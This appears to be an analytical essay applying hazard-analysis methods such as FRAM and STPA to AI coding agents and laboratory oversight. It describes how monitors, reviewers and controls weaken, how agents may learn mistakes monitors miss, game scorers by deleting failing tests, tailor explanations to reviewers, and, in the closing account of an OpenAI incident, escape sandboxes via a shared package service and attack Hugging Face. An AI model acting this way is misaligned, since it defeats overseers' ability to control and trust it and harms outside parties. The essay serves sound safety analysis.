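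In Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM model, the developer's approvals and the agent's permissions and sandbox settings act as controls during a session. But the model has no monitor that can block an action, so it may make oversight look slower than it is. For its most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic relies on either sandboxes or classifiers that can block an action before it happens. A laboratory with good blocking controls would depend less on the late score, although Anthropic had not evaluated its own blocking controls against the main dangers in its report.

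### How much people can review

The 30-minute delay and the total of roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months both come from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring, as summarised by Carlucci and colleagues. That total works out at six or seven escalations a day. A small team could look into that many if most were simple, but we can't tell from the total how long each one took.

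In OpenAI's DNS incident in September 2026, a person began looking into the problem within about 18 minutes, which suggests that the company can respond faster in some settings. The incident happened during a training run, so it does not show that the delay for ordinary internal coding has fallen.

Anthropic's April report confirms the figure of about thirty summaries a week. A first AI monitor flags suspicious activity, a second stage removes 95 per cent of the flags from one type of monitor, and software summarises the rest for a researcher. Anthropic also writes in the report that researchers review on the order of 50 trajectories (records of individual agent runs) by hand each week. The two numbers probably differ because the smaller one covers a single monitor and the larger one covers two combined.

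According to the blog rud.is (2026), which describes Anthropic's August risk report, one automated monitor still sampled a quarter of the most common coding agents' impactful actions, about the same share as in April. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this kind of monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. If people still read the same number of trajectories, they now see a smaller share of what the monitors cover. That could be acceptable if the filters select the right trajectories, but it makes the choice of filters more important.

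### Controls that weaken together

Carlucci and colleagues call their first pattern correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, staff make small adjustments that each seem sensible. They grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the number of pull requests grows. These choices come from similar pressures, such as the wish to work faster, weariness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent, so they tend to reduce safety margins together. Eventually the same problem can pass through every check. The hazards are that safeguards no longer match the model and that the agent works faster than people can intervene.

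This resembles Rasmussen's account of layered defences that gradually weaken under cost pressure. With FRAM, an analyst can also look at the policy function to see which checks share their settings.

A rise in the number of changes can by itself reduce the time reviewers spend on each one. In a hypothetical company, five reviewers each spend two hours a day on review, which gives 600 minutes in total, or 15 minutes for each of 40 daily changes. If the volume doubles to 80 with no new reviewers, each change gets seven and a half minutes. If reviewers need three minutes to open a change and work out what it is for, the time left for reading code falls from 12 minutes to four and a half, a cut of more than 60 per cent. Reviewers could insist on 15 minutes per change, but the queue would then grow by 40 changes a day.

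Real code volumes have grown faster than this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If total review time stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the attention. The company may have offset some of this by changing who reviews and what they read. Even so, HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that some people already feel human review is becoming a bottleneck.

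One response is to give part of the work to an AI reviewer. HotHardware reports that Anthropic now runs one on all proposed code changes. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is good evidence that adding a different kind of reviewer helps, but poor evidence that the AI is the better reviewer, because the sample includes only bugs that people missed. Bugs that people caught never caused an incident, so the analysis leaves out any of those that the AI might have missed.

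The closest known case of drift comes from Anthropic's training environments, where staff in spring 2026 could not vet new environments as fast as colleagues made them. Around the same time, Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It works hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Staff traced the problem to several misconfigurations, and found other faults in code that had become messy over time without any single decision causing it. The mechanism is much the same in code review, though this case occurred in training.

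Monitoring can drift too. Anthropic wrote in April that it regularly updated the second-stage filters without measuring how this affected the share of dangerous cases that reached people. Each update may well have been an improvement, but without that measurement, staff would have trouble telling whether a filter was removing only more false alarms or more real alarms as well.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists a more serious lapse from the August report, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Accumulated exceptions could have caused this, but so could one mistake in the settings. The incident alone is therefore not evidence of drift.

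Early signs would include permission exceptions that remain after the tasks they were granted for have ended, and a drop in both review time per change and the rejection rate. Either could have an innocent explanation. Several such changes in the same quarter would be more worrying, but someone has to review them together to notice the pattern.

Managers could damp the drift by giving every exception an expiry date and limiting the number of agent-written changes to what reviewers can handle. Before removing a monitoring rule, staff could test it on recorded examples of dangerous behaviour, because a rule that has never caught anything may be useless or may guard against something that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's month-long freeze on environment changes was a cruder form of damping. It helped staff find many flawed environments, but a laboratory can't freeze its codebase every year.

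### A new model under old controls

The second pattern begins when a laboratory replaces the model behind its agent. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly, but the monitors, thresholds and review rules are still tuned for the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a model swap discontinuity. The hazards are that the safeguards don't fit the new model and that the agent does work staff haven't validated it for.

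Informal controls can also fall out of date. Anthropic wrote in April that its staff knew Mythos Preview's common mistakes, such as writing vulnerable code and overclaiming research results, and so had reason to review its work. That knowledge is a useful safeguard, but it applies to only one model. If a successor wrote secure code but made rarer, stranger mistakes, reviewers still looking for the old ones could miss them.

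The same April report describes a monitor that Anthropic improved after Mythos Preview was already in internal use. The monitor first gave verdicts without reasoning through the case, and Anthropic later switched to a version that reasoned first. The detection rate on synthetic records of dangerous behaviour rose from 92 to 100 per cent, but the share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged also rose, from 0.3 to 1 per cent. With the same traffic, the next stage would have had more than three times as many flags to sort. Improving one function can thus increase the load on another, the sort of side effect that a FRAM model should help analysts anticipate.

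Both monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one they monitored, though rud.is shows that one had moved to Opus 4.8 by August. An older model can make a good monitor, since recognising a dangerous action may be easier than carrying one out. But the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was large. thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that a newer internal model was not as big a jump. Anthropic intends to use that newer model only internally, so a model can also be replaced without a public launch to draw outsiders' attention.

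The signs would appear within days of the switch to a new model, in how often the monitor flags the agent, how long its code changes are and how often reviewers reject them. Fewer flags could mean a better-behaved model or a monitor that no longer recognises bad behaviour. Staff could find out which by testing the monitor on examples of known bad behaviour in the new model's style.

Anthropic has introduced one form of damping. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, highlights a 24-hour alignment review that a model must now pass before wider internal use as an agent. A day is long enough to find common faults, but if a new model did something reckless in one session out of 10,000, testers would need about 7,000 sessions for an even chance of seeing it once.

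Reviewing the model alone is also insufficient, because the danger comes from a mismatch between the model and its controls. Staff would need to adjust the alert thresholds, standing instructions and review rules for each new model, and test them with it. Until they finish, the model could work with narrower permissions. This follows Carlucci and colleagues' constraint that a laboratory should either upgrade its safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.

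### The agent's work becomes the standard

The third pattern, codebase saturation, is a loop. The agent writes code, the developer submits it, the reviewer accepts it, and the agent later reads it as context for its next task. Each round adds to the code, tests and documentation that people and tools use to judge what is normal. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias gradually enters the tests that might have caught it. Carlucci and colleagues link this to the hazard that a system influences the criteria used to evaluate it. This can happen without any intention on the agent's part.

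For example, an agent might regard a permission check as redundant, remove it and write a test that expects access without the check. If an engineer later restores the check, the test fails and the correct change looks like the mistake. Another agent that reads the code may copy the looser style elsewhere. The bias could outlast the model that introduced it, because a new model starts from the same codebase.

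Agents certainly write enough code to feed the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its share of the whole codebase would rise more slowly. For example, if a codebase written entirely by people grew by 5 per cent a month, with an agent writing 80 per cent of the additions and nobody deleting anything, the agent would have written about 35 per cent of it after a year. These figures show how quickly the standard could shift from human-written to agent-written code, but not that any bias has accumulated. Where engineers had no time to write tests, agent-written ones may often be better than none.

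An early sign would be agents frequently changing tests in the same pull request as the code those tests check. Another would be users finding serious bugs in areas where all the tests pass.

The most direct way to damp this variability is to keep some tests independent of the agent. Anthropic runs what it calls invariant tests on infrastructure code where appropriate. For instance, if two machines should never be able to exchange network traffic, a test confirms that they can't. Such a test remains useful only if the agent can't rewrite it without careful human approval. A laboratory could also have a different model write the tests, but this helps only if the two models tend to miss different errors.

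People can also take samples that no model chose. When Anthropic checked the AI systems that scored and monitored Mythos Preview's training, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and saw few important problems that the systems had missed. A similar sample of merged code would give reviewers a standard from outside the loop.

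### Reviewers who begin with the agent's explanation

In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation shapes the review. The reviewer receives the code and explanation together and usually reads the explanation first or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code does what the explanation describes, without independently asking whether it should. Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review. It makes independent checking less effective and resembles the problem of people seeing only what automated filters pass on.

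More staff would not solve this problem, because a careful reviewer with plenty of time can still start from the wrong idea. In the hypothetical database change, the explanation that the test needed wider access would lead the reviewer to check whether the access made the test pass. A reviewer who saw only the code might first ask why a test needed customer records.

The best evidence for anchoring so far concerns an AI reviewer. In a security test, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning. People may be less easily influenced than that monitor, or more easily when they are tired, but this result doesn't show which.

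Training can also shape what an agent writes for its reviewers. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had learned this in training environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward that Anthropic had intended for honesty. Anthropic caught both habits, but they suggest that training can lead a model to tailor its explanations to whoever scores them. An honest mistake in an explanation is enough to produce the pattern Carlucci and colleagues describe, so training of this kind would make the problem worse.

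A possible early sign of anchoring is that reviewers' comments mostly concern points the agent has already raised. A laboratory could also test for anchoring directly by planting known defects in a set of changes, showing half of the reviewers the agent's explanation first and the other half the code first, and comparing how many defects each group finds. The experiment would be cheap and fairly safe if it used a few dozen reviewers and changes that never reach production.

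If the order matters, the review tool could show the code and tests first and reveal the explanation after the reviewer has written a sentence on what the change does. Removing the explanation would probably be a mistake, because reviewers need to know what a change is for. Anthropic's AI reviewer already checks for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects, which helps catch false explanations. It would not catch a change that was described accurately but should not have been made.

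### The patterns that did not survive

Carlucci and colleagues also report two patterns that they developed and then dropped. In one, an agent's ordinary work leaked sensitive information outside the company as a side effect. They judged this unrealistic given the controls they had assumed, including limits on outgoing data and approval by more than one person for access to the most sensitive material. A laboratory whose network limits were weaker in practice would have to reconsider the pattern.

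In the other case, the software that runs the controls slowly deteriorated. Carlucci and colleagues found that this was a matter of standard software quality management, and they count ordinary software faults only when these plausibly contribute to a loss of control. This distinction is hard to draw because codebase saturation also involves code quality, and Anthropic traced its accidental training on written reasoning to misconfigurations, which are ordinary software faults.

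Reporting the rejected patterns is good practice, especially since Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help identify couplings and suggest candidate patterns. A language model can produce plausible explanations of almost any diagram, so analysts have to be willing to discard some.

The patterns they kept also fit the idea of functional resonance unevenly. Drift fits well, because several functions vary together and the combined effect is larger than any one change. Model replacement fits less well, because it is a sudden alteration rather than the normal variability of a function. So does anchoring, which needs little more than one misleading explanation and one reviewer. An experienced engineer might have thought of model replacement or anchoring without drawing a FRAM model, but would have been less likely to notice that the same policy team sets the thresholds for all the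 checks.

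## Do the methods work for learned systems whose functions are not well specified?

Carlucci and colleagues could apply STECA and STPA to the coding agent unchanged, but they had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology is fairly stable, because an AI agent's output is not. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor ordinary technology.

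The other methods have the same difficulty. Hazard analysts usually begin with a description of what each part should do, and nobody has a complete one for a learned system because its behaviour comes from training. The methods still work fairly well for the people, permissions and networks around such a system. They are much worse at predicting what the system itself will do, especially if its behaviour adapts to whoever or whatever is monitoring it.

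### What the specification leaves out

An ordinary infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, has a requirement such as "deliver 5 millilitres an hour, within 5 per cent". A nurse needs this requirement to judge that a pump delivering 6 millilitres in an hour has failed, and that one delivering 4.9 millilitres one hour and 5.1 the next is varying normally.

A complete requirement gives a set A(x) of acceptable outputs for every situation x. An output outside A(x) is a failure, and differences among the outputs inside it are normal variability. Engineers who train a coding agent have no such set, only a finite number of examples, which show what is acceptable in the situations they cover, and a reward, which is a score for each attempt. An attempt can score highly without being acceptable. For example, if the scoring software gives full marks when all the tests pass, an agent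 can get full marks by deleting a test that fails. Dobbe adds that a reward function combines many dangerous situations into one quantity without specifying what they are or how to guard against them.

Suppose an agent finishes its task by giving a program access to customer records. If a company rule forbids this, the agent has failed. If no rule covers the case, one analyst may call it a failure and another a slightly careless solution, and they will not be able to settle the disagreement from the training data.

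Ordinary engineering has the same problem to a lesser degree. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, but the requirements were incomplete. Nobody has a complete specification for a doctor or a software engineer either, although professional training and law fill in much of what a job description leaves out. A laboratory can also specify some of an agent's behaviour exactly, such as which servers it may contact. A hazard analyst has to know which parts of the agent's behaviour this partial specification covers.

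### What HAZOP, STPA and FRAM depend on

| Method | What analysts need to know | What a laboratory has for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | The design intent of each step | A task prompt and general rules, while the agent chooses the steps |
| STPA | What each controller believes and how it decides | The agent's prompts, logs and written reasoning |
| FRAM | The purpose of each function and the usual range of its output | A broad purpose and a record of past output from particular models |

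In a chemical plant, "more flow" means more than the figure on the design drawing. Analysts at an AI laboratory could ask about "more commands", but no specification gives the right number of commands for fixing a bug. The guide words work better where the task sets a limit. For example, "more files than the task names" has a clear meaning if the task names the files.

STPA depends less on a specification, because analysts ask whether a command leads to a hazard in a particular context, even if every part meets its requirements. But some unsafe control actions can still be hard to identify without one. For example, Carlucci and colleagues list an unsafe control action in which the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its assigned task, but a one-line prompt rarely defines that scope.

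Analysts also have to explain why the agent ran the commands. According to Dobbe, the controller of a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it works. Staff can inspect an agent's instructions, its permissions, and the files and logs it can read, but they can only infer its model of the process from what it writes and does. After the tests at Irregular, Anthropic had to rerun its models with altered evidence to find out how they had treated signs that the internet was real.

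Carlucci and colleagues suggest that an agent may behave unsafely because training left it with a tendency to finish its task before it obeys a stop signal or waits for complete instructions. Analysts can test for this tendency, but they cannot confirm it by reading the program, whereas with ordinary software they could look for the cause in the decision logic.

FRAM analysts define each function by the outcome it must produce, as *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management of possible sepsis* (2018) explains. Carlucci and colleagues named the agent's function "to generate and execute code changes". That covers both correcting a spelling mistake and spending a day rewriting a login system, tasks with very different ranges of output. Analysts could split the function by type of task, but an agent might turn a small task into a large one halfway through.

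### Limits around the system

One reply is to constrain the whole system instead of specifying the learned part. Dobbe illustrates this with a May 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the car's automated control system could not identify the crossing lorry, and that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should have either ensured that the vision system could detect such predictable scenes or restricted it to situations where its errors could not create a hazard. Engineers could restrict the system without knowing everything it might misread.

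A closed test network is a similar constraint. Staff don't have to predict which outside addresses an agent might try, and they can check the network by trying to connect themselves. Where it applies, this is the most useful of the replies, because it holds for any model and any task.

But many harms have no such simple boundary. An agent that can write code can write insecure code, and no network setting can block only the insecure code. The laboratory then relies on a reviewer or monitor, which is often another learned system with its own incomplete specification. Rismani and colleagues encountered this with text-to-image tools, whose safety filters are classifiers that sometimes block harmless pictures and let harmful ones through.

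Engineers can write a requirement that limits how often such mistakes happen. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, did this at the Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation. They applied STPA to a system that searches managers' weekly reports for risks that affect several customers. One learned model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares these paragraphs across customers and sends those that are at least 65 per cent similar to a person. Crombie and Byrne analysed 13 control structures and proposed over 100 remedies, including a limit on false alarms that developers had to meet before they finished tuning the model.

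Like any specification, a limit of this kind can be wrong. For the hazard of too many missed risks, Crombie and Byrne's table sets a requirement on the true negative rate, the share of harmless items that the system correctly ignores. A system that ignored everything would score 100 per cent and miss every risk. This may only be a slip, since another row uses the right measure, but a developer who followed the requirement would tune the model to the wrong target.

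An overall error rate can also hide a concentrated weakness. Crombie and Byrne list the possibility that the model misses a whole category of important risks as a separate hazard, and they make the chief engineer's office responsible for periodically reviewing the model's logic. This is sensible, though reviewing the logic of a learned model is harder than their table suggests. Their slides show that engineers can fit learned components into STPA, but Crombie and Byrne do not report whether the remedies reduced errors.

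### The work around an infusion pump

The best FRAM evidence on learned components comes from hospitals. *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (Sujan, 2023) describes a study of a proposed autonomous infusion pump for an English intensive care unit with 16 beds and about 1,300 patients a year. At present, a doctor prescribes the drug, and a nurse prepares the syringe, loads the pump and sets the rate. The new pump would take over some checks, calculate the rate and adjust it to the patient's condition. The potential benefit is large, as Sujan cites an estimate of as many as 237 million medication errors a year in England, causing over 700 deaths.

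The researchers interviewed patients, healthcare professionals, and people responsible for procurement, computer systems and training, and studied how staff already worked. They then used FRAM to model both the current system and the future one, as Sujan explains in *optimising human and machine*.

Several of the resulting concerns were about work that the pump would displace. A second nurse often double-checks the drug, and the two use this time to teach and discuss. Nurses also check on the patient's wellbeing while they operate the pump. Staff on the unit had already become worse at calculating doses by hand after earlier pumps automated the calculation. The autonomous pump would also need good data, and patients' electronic records are often incomplete, so staff might spend the time they saved on entering data.

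None of this required knowing how the AI would choose a dose. FRAM was useful because the surrounding work already existed and the researchers could ask people about it. *Assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments* (2025) makes the same point about other industries, suggesting, for example, that autonomous cargo ships could disrupt the relationship between ship owners and cargo owners.

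Staff wanted to know how they would recognise that the pump was working badly. Analysts could record this question in a FRAM model but could not use the model to answer it. The model of the future system described work-as-imagined, since the pump was still a proposal. In *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) still discuss AI in pumps mainly as a possibility, and report that only 9 to 15 per cent of American hospitals have connected their pumps to electronic health records. It may be some years before anyone can compare the FRAM predictions with everyday use.

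FRAM can also help supply part of a missing specification. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* (2026) describes how researchers built a FRAM model from 28 observations of wound care after surgery and used it to work out what an assistive robot would have to support. A laboratory could observe its code reviewers in the same way. It might learn, for example, that they need the agent to list every permission it has changed, and could then make this a requirement and test the agent against it.

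### As variable as a person, but faster

According to Carlucci and colleagues, an agent's output varies as often and as widely as a person's, and depends as much on circumstances. But the agent works at machine speed and scale, and it lacks the awareness of its situation and the accountability to colleagues that restrain people. Developers and reviewers may also feel less need to check work that arrives quickly and looks finished.

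Carlucci and colleagues responded by treating the agent as a human-like function. This works better than treating it as stable technology, because analysts then look for vague, late or misleading output and ask how the next function will be affected. But comparing the agent to one person doesn't account for errors shared by many copies of it. Suppose each of 100 engineers independently has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. On average one will misread it, and a colleague will probably notice. If the engineers are replaced by 100 copies of a model that all make the same errors, there is a 1 per cent chance that every copy misreads the rule and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The average number of misreadings is the same, but when the copies are wrong there may be none left that would notice the mistake.

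The causes of variability also differ from the working conditions on Hollnagel's list. For an agent, Carlucci and colleagues point to random choices during text generation, the limits of the model's ability, a tendency to be helpful at the expense of caution, and the quality of the prompt. An extension of FRAM would probably need a separate list of conditions for agents and a way to record how many copies are running and which errors they share.

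A laboratory can measure some of this variability directly. Repeated trials are easier with an agent than with a person, since staff can give the agent the same task 1,000 times from the same starting point. For each type of task, analysts could record how often the agent's explanation was precise, acceptable or misleading. These frequencies could replace the expert guesses that Patriarca and colleagues used for their simulations.

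Rare behaviour is harder to measure, because even thousands of test runs may not include it. High overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare cases. *Are We Going Towards "No-Brainer" Safety Management?* (Paltrinieri, 2023) describes models trained on about 9,000 industrial accidents to predict how many people would die. For accidents with 10 to 100 deaths, two models were 99 per cent accurate, yet neither correctly identified any of them. Such accidents made up about 1 per cent of the records, so a model could reach this accuracy by never predicting a death toll in that range. An overall success rate for a coding agent could hide its dangerous errors in the same way.

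Testing a learned system for specific dangers is a practical substitute for fully specifying its function. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a system from Imperial College London that suggests doses of fluids and of drugs called vasopressors for patients with sepsis. The project team defined five scenarios that correspond to likely unsafe decisions, and compared the AI with human clinicians in each. Doctors may disagree about the best dose but still agree that some doses are dangerous, and the team can use the clinicians' decisions as a reference. However, the comparison covers only the dangers that the team thought to include.

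Even a good evaluation of the AI alone leaves out how people will use it. Sujan notes that an AI tool's accuracy does not predict what will happen when clinicians face an output that may be wrong. For a laboratory, this means measuring the agent and its reviewers together as well as separately.

### When the model changes

The measurements apply only to the model that staff tested. In the model-replacement pattern, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while its controls stay the same, and a hazard analysis can go out of date just as quickly. One response is to repeat the analysis for each new model.

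Much of the analysis would not need repeating. The losses would stay the same, as would a rule that the test network has no route to the internet. Staff would mainly have to measure the agent's variability again and reconsider the scenarios about how it makes decisions. At ten minutes per scenario, an analyst could review a set of about 250, like the one Carlucci and colleagues generated, in about 42 hours, which is feasible for a major release.

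Smaller changes cause more trouble because they happen more often. Staff may alter an agent's standing instructions, connect it to a new tool or retrain it slightly, and there is no established rule for when such a change invalidates the analysis. A reasonable starting point would be to repeat the measurements for every new version, and the full analysis whenever the agent gains a new permission, tool or type of task. This would still miss a change in behaviour caused by a minor edit to the prompt.

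Staff also need to know which version is running. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output, the release gate for finished reports, and an on-call engineer. The hazards include two outputs attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing, governing principles that change between runs, an unlogged call to the model, and a report sent out with unresolved errors.

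The researchers used these hazards to derive 21 principles for the analysis that the tool writes and eight for the software around it, and tied each principle to a specific point in the released code. Laboratories could copy this practice, because it lets software enforce the findings. The paper claims that classical STPA never raises such hazards, but STPA analysts routinely look for missing feedback, and an unlogged call is an example of it. The advance is probably the decision to analyse the tool at all.

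The case also helps to show that STPA works on the ordinary software and procedures around a language model. The researchers did not need a specification of the model to find these hazards, because none of them lie in the model itself. They were analysing their own tool, so the paper is better evidence that the approach is feasible than that it finds the most important dangers.

### Connections that agents make for themselves

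Agents can create new couplings while they work. One agent may leave a note in a shared folder, and another may read it as an instruction. In OpenAI's Hugging Face accident, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on a shared board.

If every agent can read what the others write, ten agents have 90 possible couplings and 100 agents have 9,900. That is too many to draw usefully one by one, but an analyst could draw the shared folder once and ask who can write to it, who reads it and whether readers treat its contents as instructions.

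People also form unofficial connections, which FRAM analysts find by interviewing staff. For agents, analysts could find some of these connections in logs. After each run, software could list every file and service the agent used and compare the list with the FRAM model. Anything not in the model would be a coupling that either the analyst had missed or the agent had just created. This could be more thorough than interviews, because people forget what they did, but it would cover only logged activity.

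Constraints also help here. If staff give each agent its own folder and block other routes, most of the unwanted couplings become impossible, but the agents can no longer cooperate through those routes, and some tasks need cooperation. Harmless contributions can also combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues include a scenario in which output that is safe by itself creates a vulnerability when combined with the existing state of the system. Restricting who may write to a folder would not prevent this if everyone involved had permission.

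### Monitors with the same blind spots

Carlucci and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may share systematic blind spots with the agent it watches, which would limit what it can detect. Lowering the alert threshold would not remove this limit, because if the monitor gives a harmful action the same score as a harmless one, a lower threshold produces more alerts about both. An AI model that reviews another model's code may have the same weakness.

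Analysts can represent blind spots that an agent and its monitor share through training in both STPA and FRAM. In STPA, they can list shared training as a reason why the monitor's feedback is wrong. In FRAM, they can add a background function for training and connect it to both the agent and the monitor. Carlucci and colleagues discuss the shared blind spots in their text, but none of the six functions in their FRAM model represents training, so the diagram does not show the connection.

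Drawing a connection between two checks does not show how strong it is. A laboratory could estimate this by planting 200 known defects and recording which ones each check misses. If an AI reviewer and a monitor each missed 20, and their misses were unrelated, about two defects would get past both. If 12 got past both, adding the second check would help much less than its separate score suggested.

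The test could be falsely reassuring if a related model wrote the defects, because that model might leave out the kinds that all the models miss. People should therefore write some of the defects, preferably based on real incidents. Using a monitor from another developer might also help, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

The monitors also need analysis. Crombie and Byrne's other trial concerned a system that looks for faint objects in infrared images, in which separate monitors check the inputs and outputs of a learned model. Those monitors needed training and tuning too, and Crombie and Byrne concluded from their analysis that developers needed tools for examining the monitors' statistics. This need is easy to overlook because a control diagram usually shows a monitor as a source of feedback without showing how it was trained and tuned.

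### Behaviour that adapts to the controls

FRAM analysts assume that people adjust their work to get it done. *Where the rubber meets the road* (2015) notes that this is so even when the result later looks like an error. An AI agent's adjustments may serve a different purpose, because its training pushes it towards a high reward. This can produce behaviour that gets past the controls even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. If engineers reward only the changes that a monitor does not flag, the agent may learn to do good work, or it may learn to make the kinds of mistake that the monitor misses. An agent might also recognise the monitor and deliberately avoid it.

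A FRAM analyst could model some evasion as an ordinary adjustment to an obstacle. Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario in which a blocked agent finds another route to its goal and weakens a safety control in the process. The analyst could model this in the same way as engineers working around slow approvals.

The method works less well when the agent's errors depend on what the monitor can see. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's changes are harmful and the monitor misses one harmful change in ten. If the agent's errors are unrelated to the monitor's, one change in 1,000 is both harmful and undetected. If the agent has learned which harmful changes the monitor misses, and all its harmful changes are of that kind, the figure rises to one in 100. An analyst who rated the agent and the monitor separately would underestimate the rate of undetected harmful changes tenfold.

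Evaluation can fail for the same reason. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the laboratory will measure a narrower range of behaviour than the agent shows in ordinary use. More test runs would then make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

STPA handles this better because its loss scenarios can include hostile behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues list misleading feedback and an agent that detects a shutdown signal and acts before the shutdown is complete. Crombie and Byrne's list of 21 ways for a control loop to go wrong includes unsafe input from another controller, possibly an adversary. Analysts can study these cases without deciding whether the agent has motives. But a list of possible moves does not show how a capable opponent would combine them.

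A laboratory therefore needs a separate adversarial analysis, in which testers, or an AI model acting for them, try to get a harmful change past the controls. Because the attackers look for the weakest point, the exercise does not depend on the assumption that errors are unrelated. It also tests the controls as they work in practice, including the people who read the alerts.

The result depends on how capable the attackers are. People may be slower or less inventive than the agent, and a model that plays the attacker may hold back for the same reason an agent would behave well in an evaluation. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence about the controls than a successful one. A short exercise would also reveal little about controls that weaken over several months of ordinary work.

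FRAM analysts could make the exercise more useful by telling the attackers which delays to test. They might have found that monitoring scores arrive 30 minutes after a session ends, or that staff take longer to respond to alerts during shift changes. The attackers could submit a harmful change at those times. If it got through, the laboratory would know that an agent could exploit a delay its staff regarded as normal.

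## How well do the methods explain OpenAI's Hugging Face accident?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped through a service that OpenAI's staff had rebuilt days earlier. People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. Unknown security flaws explain part of the accident, and an ordinary fault tree could show them. But they do not explain why nobody stopped the tests, or why the agents escaped again so soon after the repair. CAST and FRAM are more useful for these questions, although neither can supply facts that OpenAI has not published.

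### From a blocked task to a break-in

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the fullest organisational history. OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. Agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package service called Artifactory, which stored software and could fetch more from outside. Agents in many separate runs shared a login.

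On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The shared login already allowed this, so the agents did not need a security flaw.

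By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. Security monitoring raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

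The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other evidence that agents had taken control. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weak points they knew of. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know the message board existed or appreciate what the agents' communication meant.

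Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and set up a new board later that day. They then found Hugging Face users' login details already exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they used these details, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

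Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents had begun attacking OpenAI's research systems. An alert about this on 19 July started an investigation, through which OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. Without this separate attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package service.

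### What METR and Redwood were able to examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. Their evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs.

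OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. The board may not have been the only thing that drew them in, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way to cheat and so to find the board.

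Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the automated scorer. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would not have stopped agents that wanted to learn about the scorer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's companion to the technical report, adds that the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

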